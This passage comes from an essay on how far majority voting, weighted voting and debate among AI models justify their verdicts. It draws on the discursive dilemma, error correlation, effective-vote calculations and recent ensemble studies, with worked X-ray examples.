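| | P | Q | P and Q |
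|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The ensemble therefore reports a fracture if it votes on P and Q separately and draws the conclusion from the results, but reports no fracture if it votes on the conclusion directly. In the contract case, most judges likewise accepted each condition for liability, but most rejected liability itself.

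This is the discursive dilemma, and it can be more extreme. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these reasons, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each reason has a majority of two to one. A vote on the reasons would therefore commit the group to a sacrifice that no member supports.

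List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They require a procedure for turning the members' judgements into the group's to work for every combination of consistent members, to treat all members alike, and to treat all claims alike, so that the group's judgement on a claim depends only on who accepts it. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes whatever follows from them.

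The table contains most of the proof. If the procedure treats all members alike and all claims alike, whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many members support it. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so it must accept "P and Q". But that implies P, which the group has also rejected. The same argument works for any larger odd number of members. The argument for even-sized groups is simpler, because a claim and its negation can tie.

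A group therefore has to give something up. List and Pettit discuss several ways of doing so:

- It can give priority to some claims, vote only on those and deduce the rest. The members may disagree about which claims should come first, though.
- It can give one person the authority to decide, as an ensemble does when it hands everything to a judge.
- It can try to bring the members' views closer together. If they can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, majority voting with an odd number of members is always consistent.
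- It can leave questions open. With k claims to settle, a group that accepts a claim only if more than (k−1)/k of its members support it will never contradict itself. For P, Q and "P and Q" this means more than two thirds, which in a group of three means everyone.

List and Pettit conclude that a group can't always be both responsive to its members on every question and rational as a whole, although familiar practices let groups work around the problem. They don't argue that either of the two votes is better than the other at finding the truth.

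Reliability may not decide between voting on the reasons and voting on the conclusion either. Suppose that the conclusion is true exactly when P and Q both are, and that three models each judge P correctly 70% of the time and Q correctly 70% of the time. Suppose also that all their errors are independent and that the four combinations of true and false are equally common. Voting on the reasons then gives the right conclusion 80.7% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 80.9% of the time, so overall accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either method. Voting on the reasons is more accurate when the conclusion is true, and less accurate otherwise.

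On the evidence view, it also matters that a vote on the reasons always yields a verdict with an argument that someone else can check. That argument can still be wrong. In this example, the group judges both reasons correctly only 61.5% of the time, and on about 19% of questions it reaches a true conclusion from at least one false reason. These all count as successes if reliability is measured only by whether the conclusions are true.

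### Whether voting improves the reasons

Self-consistency, the vote among many answers from one model, often raises accuracy. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asks whether it also improves the reasoning. Mehta tested four models, then among the best available, on 100 school mathematics problems and compared a single solution with the most frequent answer from 5 and from 20 solutions.

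To measure faithfulness, Mehta also asked each model for the number with no explanation. If this answer matched the one at the end of a written solution, the solution scored 0, since the model might have added the reasoning afterwards. If the two answers differed, the solution scored 1, because writing out the reasoning had changed the answer. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 solutions | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 solutions |
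|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0%, 90.0%, 86.0% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0%, 99.0%, 98.0% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0%, 86.0%, 83.0% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain with five solutions. Faithfulness changed significantly for Claude with both 5 and 20 solutions, and for DeepSeek with 20. Many individual results also changed in both directions, which the totals don't show. With 20 solutions, GPT-5.2 solved 18 of the 22 problems it had missed at first but missed 10 of the 78 it had got right. Claude gained 14 problems and lost 18.

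Mehta's explanation for Claude is that it "overthinks", second-guessing correct answers when it has to reason explicitly several times. This is hard to accept because the experiment drew each solution separately from the same prompt, so no solution could depend on how many others there were. The average faithfulness of a solution should be about the same with 1, 5 or 20 solutions, and a jump from 0.270 to 0.891 is far too big to be chance. Something in the measurement probably changed. Mehta accessed the models through an outside service and notes that this limited control over model versions and stored responses. Another possible cause is the program that extracted the final answers, which took the last number in the text when it found nothing better. A misread answer would usually count as wrong and would also seem to differ from the bare answer, lowering accuracy and raising faithfulness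 together, as happened with Claude.

GPT-5.2's result is more believable. With five solutions, its accuracy rose by 12 points while its faithfulness hardly changed, as one would expect, because a vote selects an answer without changing the solutions. If only reliability counts, the five-solution verdicts are better justified than the single-solution ones. On the evidence view, they are better justified only if the winning answers also have better support, and these figures don't show that they do.

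In any case, the score measures whether the written reasoning produced the answer, and it would take a separate test to establish whether that reasoning supports the answer. Mehta points out that a solution can count as faithful and still contain logical errors. A solution can also be sound but unfaithful, as when a person multiplies 12 by 12 in her head and then writes out a correct calculation. Silva's tea-leaf jurors had excellent evidence, but it played the wrong part in their thinking. A model could also reach its answers by sound reasoning that its written solution doesn't reflect.

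### True verdicts with conflicting reasons

Suppose a bone is fractured and three models all report a fracture, but each locates it in a different place and classifies the rest of the bone as healthy. At least two of the explanations are false. Lackey's account implies that the verdict is unjustified, because the models' grounds for it don't cohere. A reliabilist can often reach the same conclusion without mentioning coherence, by asking how often verdicts are true when the explanations conflict like this.

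Suppose that half of all X-rays show a single fracture, in one of ten places. When there is a fracture, each model independently gives the right location 60% of the time, gives a wrong location 10% of the time and misses the fracture 30% of the time. When the bone is healthy, each model reports a fracture 30% of the time, at a random location. Each model is therefore right about whether there is a fracture 70% of the time, as before.

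| What the three yes answers say | Share of fractured bones | Share of healthy bones | Probability of a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All name the same place | 21.60% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Two name the same place | 11.03% | 0.73% | 93.8% |
| All name different places | 1.67% | 1.94% | 46.2% |
| Any three yes answers | 34.30% | 2.70% | 92.7% |

When all three models say the bone is broken but each places the break somewhere different, they are right less than half the time. Anyone can see that their explanations conflict without knowing whether the bone is broken, so the reliability of the verdict should be measured over cases with this kind of conflict. The verdict is then unjustified on the reliabilist's own terms, even when it happens to be true.

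This answer depends on how the models work. Suppose instead that they detect fractures from some general feature of the image, then name a location at random because the prompt asks for one. Their explanations will nearly always conflict, but the conflict will carry no information, and a unanimous yes will still be right 92.7% of the time. The reliabilist will call that verdict justified, and Lackey need not disagree, because the models never based their answers on the locations. So it matters whether the models' written reasons are their real ones, which is what Mehta was trying to measure.

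The two approaches disagree about the three detectives with the 99% probability of a theft. The detectives' grounds are real but conflict, so Lackey's first condition fails, even though the conclusion is about as well supported as conclusions ever are. The condition's requirement of coherence seems too strict here. A requirement that the total evidence support the verdict avoids this problem and gives the same result as reliability does.

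Lackey also cares about conflicting grounds because a group can't use a belief that rests on them well in deciding what to do next. Nagel replies that such a belief can still explain much of what a group does. Half of an anti-vaccination group might think that a vaccine fails to prevent serious illness because the company faked its data, and the other half because the illness isn't serious, and both halves will oppose spending money on it. Nagel would call the group's belief irrational, while Lackey denies that the group has a belief at all. But Lackey is right that this kind of agreement soon stops helping a group decide what to do. A museum that knows only that one of its guards is planning a theft can change the locks, but it can't tell which guard to deny a key.

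## How far shared errors limit any voting rule

A majority vote is less reliable when AI models share errors, even if each model is just as accurate on its own and the votes are counted correctly. Models can agree on a wrong answer because they all learned from the same mislabelled X-rays, for example. Similarly, if twenty museum guards suspect someone because they all heard the same rumour, their agreement is little more evidence than one guard's suspicion.

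Suppose again that three models are each right 70% of the time. On half of all X-rays they answer independently. On the other half they all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The majority is right on 78.4% of the X-rays in the independent half and 70% in the shared half, or 74.2% overall. Adding more models of the same kind raises the majority's accuracy toward 100% in the independent half but leaves it at 70% in the shared half, so no number of models can lift the ensemble above 85%.

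Testing any one model would not reveal this problem, since each is still right 70% of the time, and neither would inspecting the script that counts the votes. The dependence is a relation between the models, not a property of any one of them or of the vote count.

### How many independent votes an ensemble is worth

The usual measure of this dependence is the error correlation, r. It is 0 when two models err independently and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the two models are wrong with probabilities e₁ and e₂, the probability that both are wrong is

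e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to separate the overlap due to the models' error rates from the overlap due to correlation. In the shared-draw example r is 0.5, so two models are both wrong on 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of X-rays, compared with 9% if the models were independent.

For a whole ensemble, we can ask how many independent voters would carry as much information. The share of members that are right varies from question to question. With k independent members its variance is v/k, where v is the variance of a single member's result. If every pair has correlation r, the variance grows to v(1+(k−1)r)/k. Independent voters would have to number

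k / (1 + (k−1)r)

to produce the same variance, and this is the effective number of votes. With r = 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 votes and nine are worth 1.8. As k grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so here even a million models are worth fewer than two votes.

### When all the members see the same evidence

Later theorists have relaxed several of Condorcet's assumptions. For example, members need not be equally reliable, as long as their average reliability exceeds one half, as Karge recounts in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026). Independence is much harder to give up, for reasons Franz Dietrich and Christian List explained in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004).

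Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate signal of the truth. But jurors all see the same witnesses and exhibits, not the crime itself, so the truth affects their votes only through this shared evidence. Dietrich and List therefore assume that jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed, and that each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority becomes nearly certain to reach the conclusion that the evidence suggests. That conclusion may be false, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

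Suppose that 20% of X-rays are misleading, because a fracture is hidden behind another bone or a harmless shadow looks like a break. Each model independently agrees with an ideal reader of the image five times out of six. Each model is then right 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 70% of the time, as before. The majority of three models is right 75.6% of the time, and the majority of a million 80% of the time.

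The table compares four ensembles of three models that are each right 70% of the time. The last row, where mistakes always come in pairs, is the case from the whole-system view.

| How the errors overlap | Correlation r | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, beyond chance | 0 | 3 | 78.4% |
| One image, misleading in 20% of cases | 0.34 | 1.8 | 75.6% |
| One shared draw, half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 | 74.2% |
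| Mistakes always in pairs | 0.29 | 1.9 | 55.0% |

The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine accuracy. The ensemble with paired mistakes has more effective votes than the one with shared draws, yet its majority is wrong far more often. The correlation between pairs, r, doesn't determine the limit for large ensembles either. The misleading images have a lower r than the shared draws, but their limit is 80%, compared with 85% for the shared draws.

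### Nine models with about two votes' worth of information

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a real ensemble falls short of independence. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven model families. In MNLI and SNLI, they read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each of these three tests used 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and the most common label counted as correct. A fourth test, RewardBench, asked which of two chatbot answers was better.

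On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

| Test | Effective votes | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best single model | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
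| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli recorded how often each model confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high agreement among people. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently from these records. On MNLI, it predicted that all nine models would be wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51.

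On MNLI, the vote scored 4.5 points above the nine models' average of 67.5%. But the best model alone did practically as well on MNLI and clearly better on the other three tests. When Kohli removed one model at a time, the vote's accuracy on MNLI rose in six of the nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. New wording and a different label order also had almost no effect. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the vote's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

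Kohli's simulation allowed for the possibility that models err together because they find the same items hard, but this explained only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, or 13.5% with finer difficulty bands. However, the simulation measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and every model may still get an item wrong that people all find easy. Errors that overlap because the questions are hard limit a vote just as much as errors that overlap because of shared training.

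Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison probably favours the people for two reasons. The simulated panels drew labels at random from the hundred given for each item, which hides any groups of people who tend to make the same mistakes. The same hundred people had also decided which label was correct.

### How common shared errors are

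Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined many more models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The first had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second had 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

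These figures measure which mistake the models make, and this matters when there are more than two options. Four correct votes can beat nine wrong ones if the wrong votes are spread evenly over three options, but they lose if all nine go to the same option.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If each model's wrong answers are split 70%, 20% and 10% among the three wrong options, two models that err independently will still agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. More accurate models have also been found to agree more on their errors, even after accounting for shared developers, architectures and sizes, and plausible wrong options alone can't easily explain this. Mistakes in the answer key may be part of the cause, since two good models will often agree on the true answer when the key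 is wrong.

Shared errors also affect ensembles that use a model as a judge in the final step. Kim and colleagues scored models by whether their answers matched a judge model's own. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports even more frequent shared wrong answers in a test of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the answers, but that no voting rule can recover them without an answer key.

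This goes further than their results. They tested only a plain vote, in which a model that scored 57.7% counted as much as one that scored 90.5%. The vote still scored about 10 points higher than the average member. And the 98.4% figure is very weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models choosing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

Repeated answers from a single model share the most errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions with popular misconceptions. In their mathematical model, each member has a hidden score, part of it common to all members and part its own, and votes yes if the score falls below a cutoff. The correlation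 between these scores, ρ, is higher than the correlation between the resulting errors, so we can't compare it directly with Kohli's r. For models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated samples of the same model, the median ρ was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples had almost no effect.

More members average out only the individual parts of the scores. If each member is right with probability p, above one half, and ρ is above zero, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

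Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. With members that are right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.6, this comes to 13.9%. A single member is wrong 20% of the time, so even infinitely many members would remove less than a third of the errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found that the accuracy of an ensemble's members matters more than their differences. They used simple classifiers to read, from the internal activity of 15 models, whether each model judged a claim to be true or false. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%,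 so a developer has much more to gain from choosing an accurate pair than from choosing models from different families.

### What a better rule can gain from the same members

A plain vote ignores how good the members are, whereas log-odds weights take account of it. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend these weights to questions with K options. A member that is right with probability π then gets the weight

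log(π(K−1)/(1−π)).

A member that is right 40% of the time has a negative weight on yes-or-no questions, because it does worse than chance. On questions with four options, where guessing would be right only 25% of the time, its weight is log(0.4 × 3/0.6) = 0.69.

The weighted vote is often only slightly more accurate than its best member, since one member with 90% accuracy outvotes two with 70%. If a third 70% member is added, the three can overrule the best one when they all agree on a different answer, but this raises accuracy only from 90% to 91%.

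Developers can estimate the weights from agreement alone, as Rozza and colleagues did. Suppose three independent members answer yes-or-no questions, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is the reliability of member i. Members i and j agree with probability (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2. If the first member agrees with each of the others on 66% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 58%, then a₁a₂ and a₁a₃ are both 0.32 and a₂a₃ is 0.16. So a₁² = 0.32 × 0.32/0.16 = 0.64. Assuming that members do better than chance, a₁ is 0.8 and the first member is 90% reliable. The same calculation gives 70% for the other two.

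Shared errors can make this method rank the members wrongly. Suppose that the second and third members are copies of each other, each still right 70% of the time. They now agree on every question, so a₂a₃ appears to be 1. This agreement inflates their estimated accuracy to 100%, while the estimate for the first member, which is actually the best of the three, is only 66%. Something like this may have happened in Kohli's MNLI test, where a vote with weights estimated from agreement scored 70.7%, less than the plain vote.

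Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check for shared errors that doesn't need correct answers either. They ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. In the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the data.

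Researchers disagree about how much a better voting rule helps. Kohli found that established weighting methods close at most 11% of the gap between the accuracy of the plain vote and the accuracy expected of independent models. A method based on the correlations themselves closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the plain vote on AlphaNLI. By contrast, Rozza and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.0% to 76.9%.

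More than half of that gain came from using the probabilities each model gave, not just its top answer. A model may give answer A a 51% chance and B 49%, but a vote counts only A. If two models answer like this and a third gives B 95%, a vote chooses A, while adding up the probabilities clearly favors B. Rozza and colleagues gained 8.4 points by adding up the probabilities, and another 5.5 by weighting the models with log-odds estimated from agreement.

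*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts a method Roger Cooke developed for combining human experts' forecasts. Each model assigns a probability to every possible answer on a set of trial questions with known answers. Its weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct answers, so a single confident mistake lowers the weight sharply. For example, a model that gives the correct answer 90% on three questions and 1% on a fourth has a geometric mean of 0.29. With 30% on the fourth, the mean would be 0.68. A model's weight can differ between subjects.

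The table compares these results with those of Ai and colleagues, who tested four models on preferences between chatbot answers (UltraFeedback), exam questions (MMLU) and predictions of which women would drop out of a maternal health programme (ARMMAN). They weighted the models by agreement alone.

| Members and questions | Plain vote | Better rule | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozza and colleagues: nine small models, mixed questions | 63.0% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
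| Ai and colleagues: four models, UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Ai and colleagues: four models, MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Ai and colleagues: four models, ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Zheng and Zhang: three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Zheng and Zhang: seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 84.2% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Zheng and Zhang: seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.3% | 94.3% | 93.5% |

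The rules in the table beat the plain vote by between half a point and 14 points, but none beats the best single member by more than about 2 points. Kohli's disagreement with Rozza and colleagues therefore comes mostly from the baseline. Rozza's plain vote was 12 points worse than the best model because weak models outvoted it, so a good rule had many errors to correct. Zheng and Zhang's results fit this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, adding four mostly weaker models to the three strong ones lowered the plain vote from 87.0% to 84.2%. With Cooke's weights, the seven models scored 87.8%, about the same as the three strong models alone.

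The models in Kohli's ensemble were too similar in accuracy for such a repair, at least on MNLI, where they ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. One of the weighting methods gave each model a weight equal to its accuracy. The four best models then had a total weight of 2.78 and the five worst had 3.30, so the weights could do little more than break ties.

But Kohli goes too far in concluding that the problem is the correlated votes rather than the rule. Following the best model is a weighted vote that puts all the weight on one member, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI. It requires knowing which model is best, but so does any weighting based on measured accuracy. The gap is also a demanding standard, because it compares real rules with what they would achieve if the models were independent, and no rule can make them independent.

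How much an ensemble helps also depends on the kind of question. Rozza and colleagues' ensemble beat the best model by 2 points, and most of that gain came from school mathematics, where that model was weak and one of the others was strong. On the other questions, the ensemble did about as well as the best model. Like Daoust's erratic jurors, a member that is poor overall can help if it is good where the others are bad.

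Better voting rules are least able to help when the majority shares a mistake. Ai and colleagues selected MMLU questions on which at least two of their four models gave the same wrong answer. Their best rule was right on 24.8% of these, compared with 17.2% for the plain vote. Another rule they propose, which subtracts from each option's votes the number expected if the other models had answered differently, scored 18.7%. Both rules use patterns of agreement, but the main proofs that they work assume that the models' errors are independent given the right answer.

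No voting rule can gain much from repeated samples of one model. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers from a small model to each of 12,032 questions and divided each question's answers into 16 groups. Each group kept more weight on its own answer if its members agreed, and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Picking the correct answer whenever any group had it would have raised accuracy to only 44.7%. Sixteen independent random guesses at a question with ten options would include the correct answer about 81% of the time, which shows how similar the groups' answers were.

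A rule can also let members abstain. Karge proves a version of Condorcet's theorem for members that first learn how reliable they are and then vote only if they are confident enough. This keeps weak members from diluting the vote, but the proof still assumes that the members' private answers are independent.

Some of the clearest gains come from considering how serious each kind of mistake is. A hospital that fears missed fractures more than false alarms might act on one yes out of three. Li and Hai compared such thresholds with a majority vote, using a loss that weighs false acceptances against false rejections. Choosing the threshold to reflect those weights, while still assuming independence, reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50, and accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. So a good combining rule can make an ensemble more useful even when it can't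 make it much more accurate, and most of this benefit didn't require knowing how the errors overlap.

### What the four views can claim

Defenders of the member view can point out that nothing in these experiments helped as reliably as good members. In Kohli's tests, a single model usually did better than the vote, and in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a pair of models mattered more than its diversity. But the member view still leaves out how the members' errors overlap.

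Rozza and colleagues gained 5.5 points without changing any model, by weighting the same outputs differently. Supporters of the final-step view can cite this gain in reply, but the weights helped only because they matched the members' reliabilities, and the same weights attached to the wrong models would have made the verdicts worse. A rule that uses only votes also treats nine matching answers the same way whether they come from nine sound judgements or from one shared mistake.

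The whole-system view fits these findings best, because on that view the dependence between members is part of the process being assessed. Even on this view, the effective number of votes is a poor substitute for testing the ensemble itself.

On the evidence view, two ensembles with the same error rate can differ in whether their verdicts are justified. Suppose that one ensemble is wrong on 20% of X-rays because the images are misleading, and another is wrong on 20% because all its models learned to trust a printed label. The first ensemble's verdicts can be justified even when they are false, because they fit the evidence. The second ensemble relies on the label, which is a bad reason for a verdict even if the verdict is true. To correct its errors, the first ensemble needs another X-ray of the bone, taken from a different angle, whereas adding a model trained on other hospitals' X-rays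 could correct the second.

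## Whether debate changes the members or only combines them

Debate makes it harder to separate what an ensemble's members contribute from what its final step contributes, because the members revise their answers after reading one another's. Each answer may therefore depend on the others before they are counted.

Suppose five models err independently, each is right on 60% of X-rays, and justification requires a reliability of 65%. If they split three to two, the verdict is unjustified on the member view, since no model reaches the threshold. Now suppose each model receives all five answers and switches to the majority answer before the count. Each model is then right whenever the original majority was, which is 68.3% of the time. All five now pass the threshold and agree, so the verdict has as much support as Goldman's proportion principle can give it. Yet the verdict is the same and is based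 on the same five readings of the X-ray. On the whole-system view, its justification has not changed, because the ensemble is right 68.3% of the time either way.

A model in a real debate might copy like this, or another model's argument might make it notice something it had missed. The member itself improves only in the second case. The evidence on which of these happens comes from debates where members discuss a question and then vote, and from debates where debaters argue before a judge, who decides.

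### Debate followed by a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, whose subjects included arithmetic, medicine and preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers compared the majority vote among the first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. They tested three forms of debate. In the first, each copy read all the others' responses. In the second, each copy read only some of them, and in the third, a central model merged them.

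| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Debate was more accurate than a single copy but lost part of the accuracy gained by voting. Longer debates were less accurate. When every copy of Qwen read all the others' answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

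The averages make debate look worse for Qwen than it usually was. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the best debate 76%, but on the other six benchmarks the vote averaged 73.2% and the best debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stayed about 2 points ahead even without arithmetic.

### Why counting answers adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of debate. Each member has some points for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the member's total points. After each round, the member adds one point for every answer it has read, including its own.

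Suppose five members each start with three points for the true answer and two for a false one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are true. Each member adds one point for every answer, so on average it ends the round with six points out of ten for the true answer, which is still 60%. In any particular debate, its chance of being right may rise or fall.

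| True answers in the first round | Probability | Each member's chance of being right in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In this model, lucky and unlucky debates balance, so on average discussion leaves the members as reliable as they were.

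The majority vote gets slightly worse, falling from 68.3% correct on the first answers to 66.7% on the second-round answers. The members are no less reliable, but the same five answers have now influenced all of them, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.05. This may partly explain why longer debates did worse.

The proof assumes that members respond to how many others gave an answer rather than how good their arguments were, so a false answer attracts as much support as a true one given by the same number of members. It also assumes that each member's belief matches the average belief of those it reads, which is natural for copies of one model. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five copies from round to round and found that it stayed roughly flat, as the proof predicts.

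They then changed the rules so that a copy kept a correct answer for good once it had given one, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. This rule requires an answer key, and it also rewards luck, since a copy that guesses at random gets another chance in every round. Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the correct one. In one, copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, each copy switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but even the best result, about 76%, was slightly below the plain vote.

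### What talk can add when members are unequal

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2016), in *Voting, deliberation and truth*, model a jury whose members have all seen the same evidence and vote several times, with discussion in between. Each juror's reliability stays fixed, but the jurors learn through discussion how reliable their colleagues are. Before voting again, each juror updates her opinion in light of the others' votes, giving more weight to those she thinks more reliable.

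If all the jurors are equally reliable, more often right than wrong, and know this about each other, they always end up agreeing with the majority in the first vote. Their unanimous verdict is therefore exactly as reliable as that vote, even if it was close. If they misjudge each other's reliability, talking can make the group less reliable than just voting.

Discussion can help when some jurors are more reliable than others. In one simulation, two thirds of the jurors were right 60% of the time and the rest 75%. A group of 15 did better by deliberating than by voting if each juror's first estimates of the others' reliabilities were within about 0.4 of the true values. In a group of 33, estimates within about 0.6 were enough. These conditions are easy to meet, though the estimates did cluster around the true values.

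If the forecasters in Goldman's weather bureau learned from discussion which two of them were best, they could close much of the 5-point gap between their majority vote and the best weighted vote. But Hartmann and Rafiee Rad point out that someone who already knew everyone's reliability would do best to take a weighted vote. In their model, discussion only combines the members, because it helps find the right weights but doesn't make anyone better at judging the evidence. They also treat the votes in every round as independent, though they admit that real jurors' votes may not be independent after the jurors have listened to the same people.

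### Debates that beat the vote

A good argument can also show a member something it had overlooked in the evidence, which neither model allows for. More recent experiments suggest that this sometimes happens.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares voting and debate using similar amounts of computation. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and voting 58.2%. Most of the gain with Qwen came from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without those questions, debate's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, debate did better than voting on four of the eight sets of questions and worse on the other four.

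They divide the gain from debate into three parts. Let H be the share of questions on which only a minority is right at first, N the share on which nobody is, and V the share on which the vote is right. If debate then produces the right answer on a fraction R of the first group and I of the second, and loses it on a fraction L of the third, its gain over the vote is

H × R + N × I − V × L.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports 1,754 debates among three models from different companies. The majority was right in 74.3% of them, and only a minority was right in another 10.0%. A procedure that recovered 40% of those minority answers would raise accuracy by 4 points, but the gain would disappear if it also overturned 5.4% of the majority's correct answers. Unlike an auditor that chooses among existing answers, debate can produce a correct answer that no member gave at first.

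Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judge to the members' answers before and after debate to find out what discussion itself added. Accuracy was 76.5% with the first answers and 78.5% with those from the third round. Because the judge was the same, the answers must have improved. Debate in these groups evidently didn't follow the martingale model, in which discussion leaves members' accuracy unchanged on average.

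The researchers also showed the models correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The models leaned more towards the true answer after reading the correct argument. This is good evidence that they respond to what an argument says, and not only to the number of members who agree. It doesn't show that good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, because a model that followed every argument equally would also lean towards the true answer after reading the correct one.

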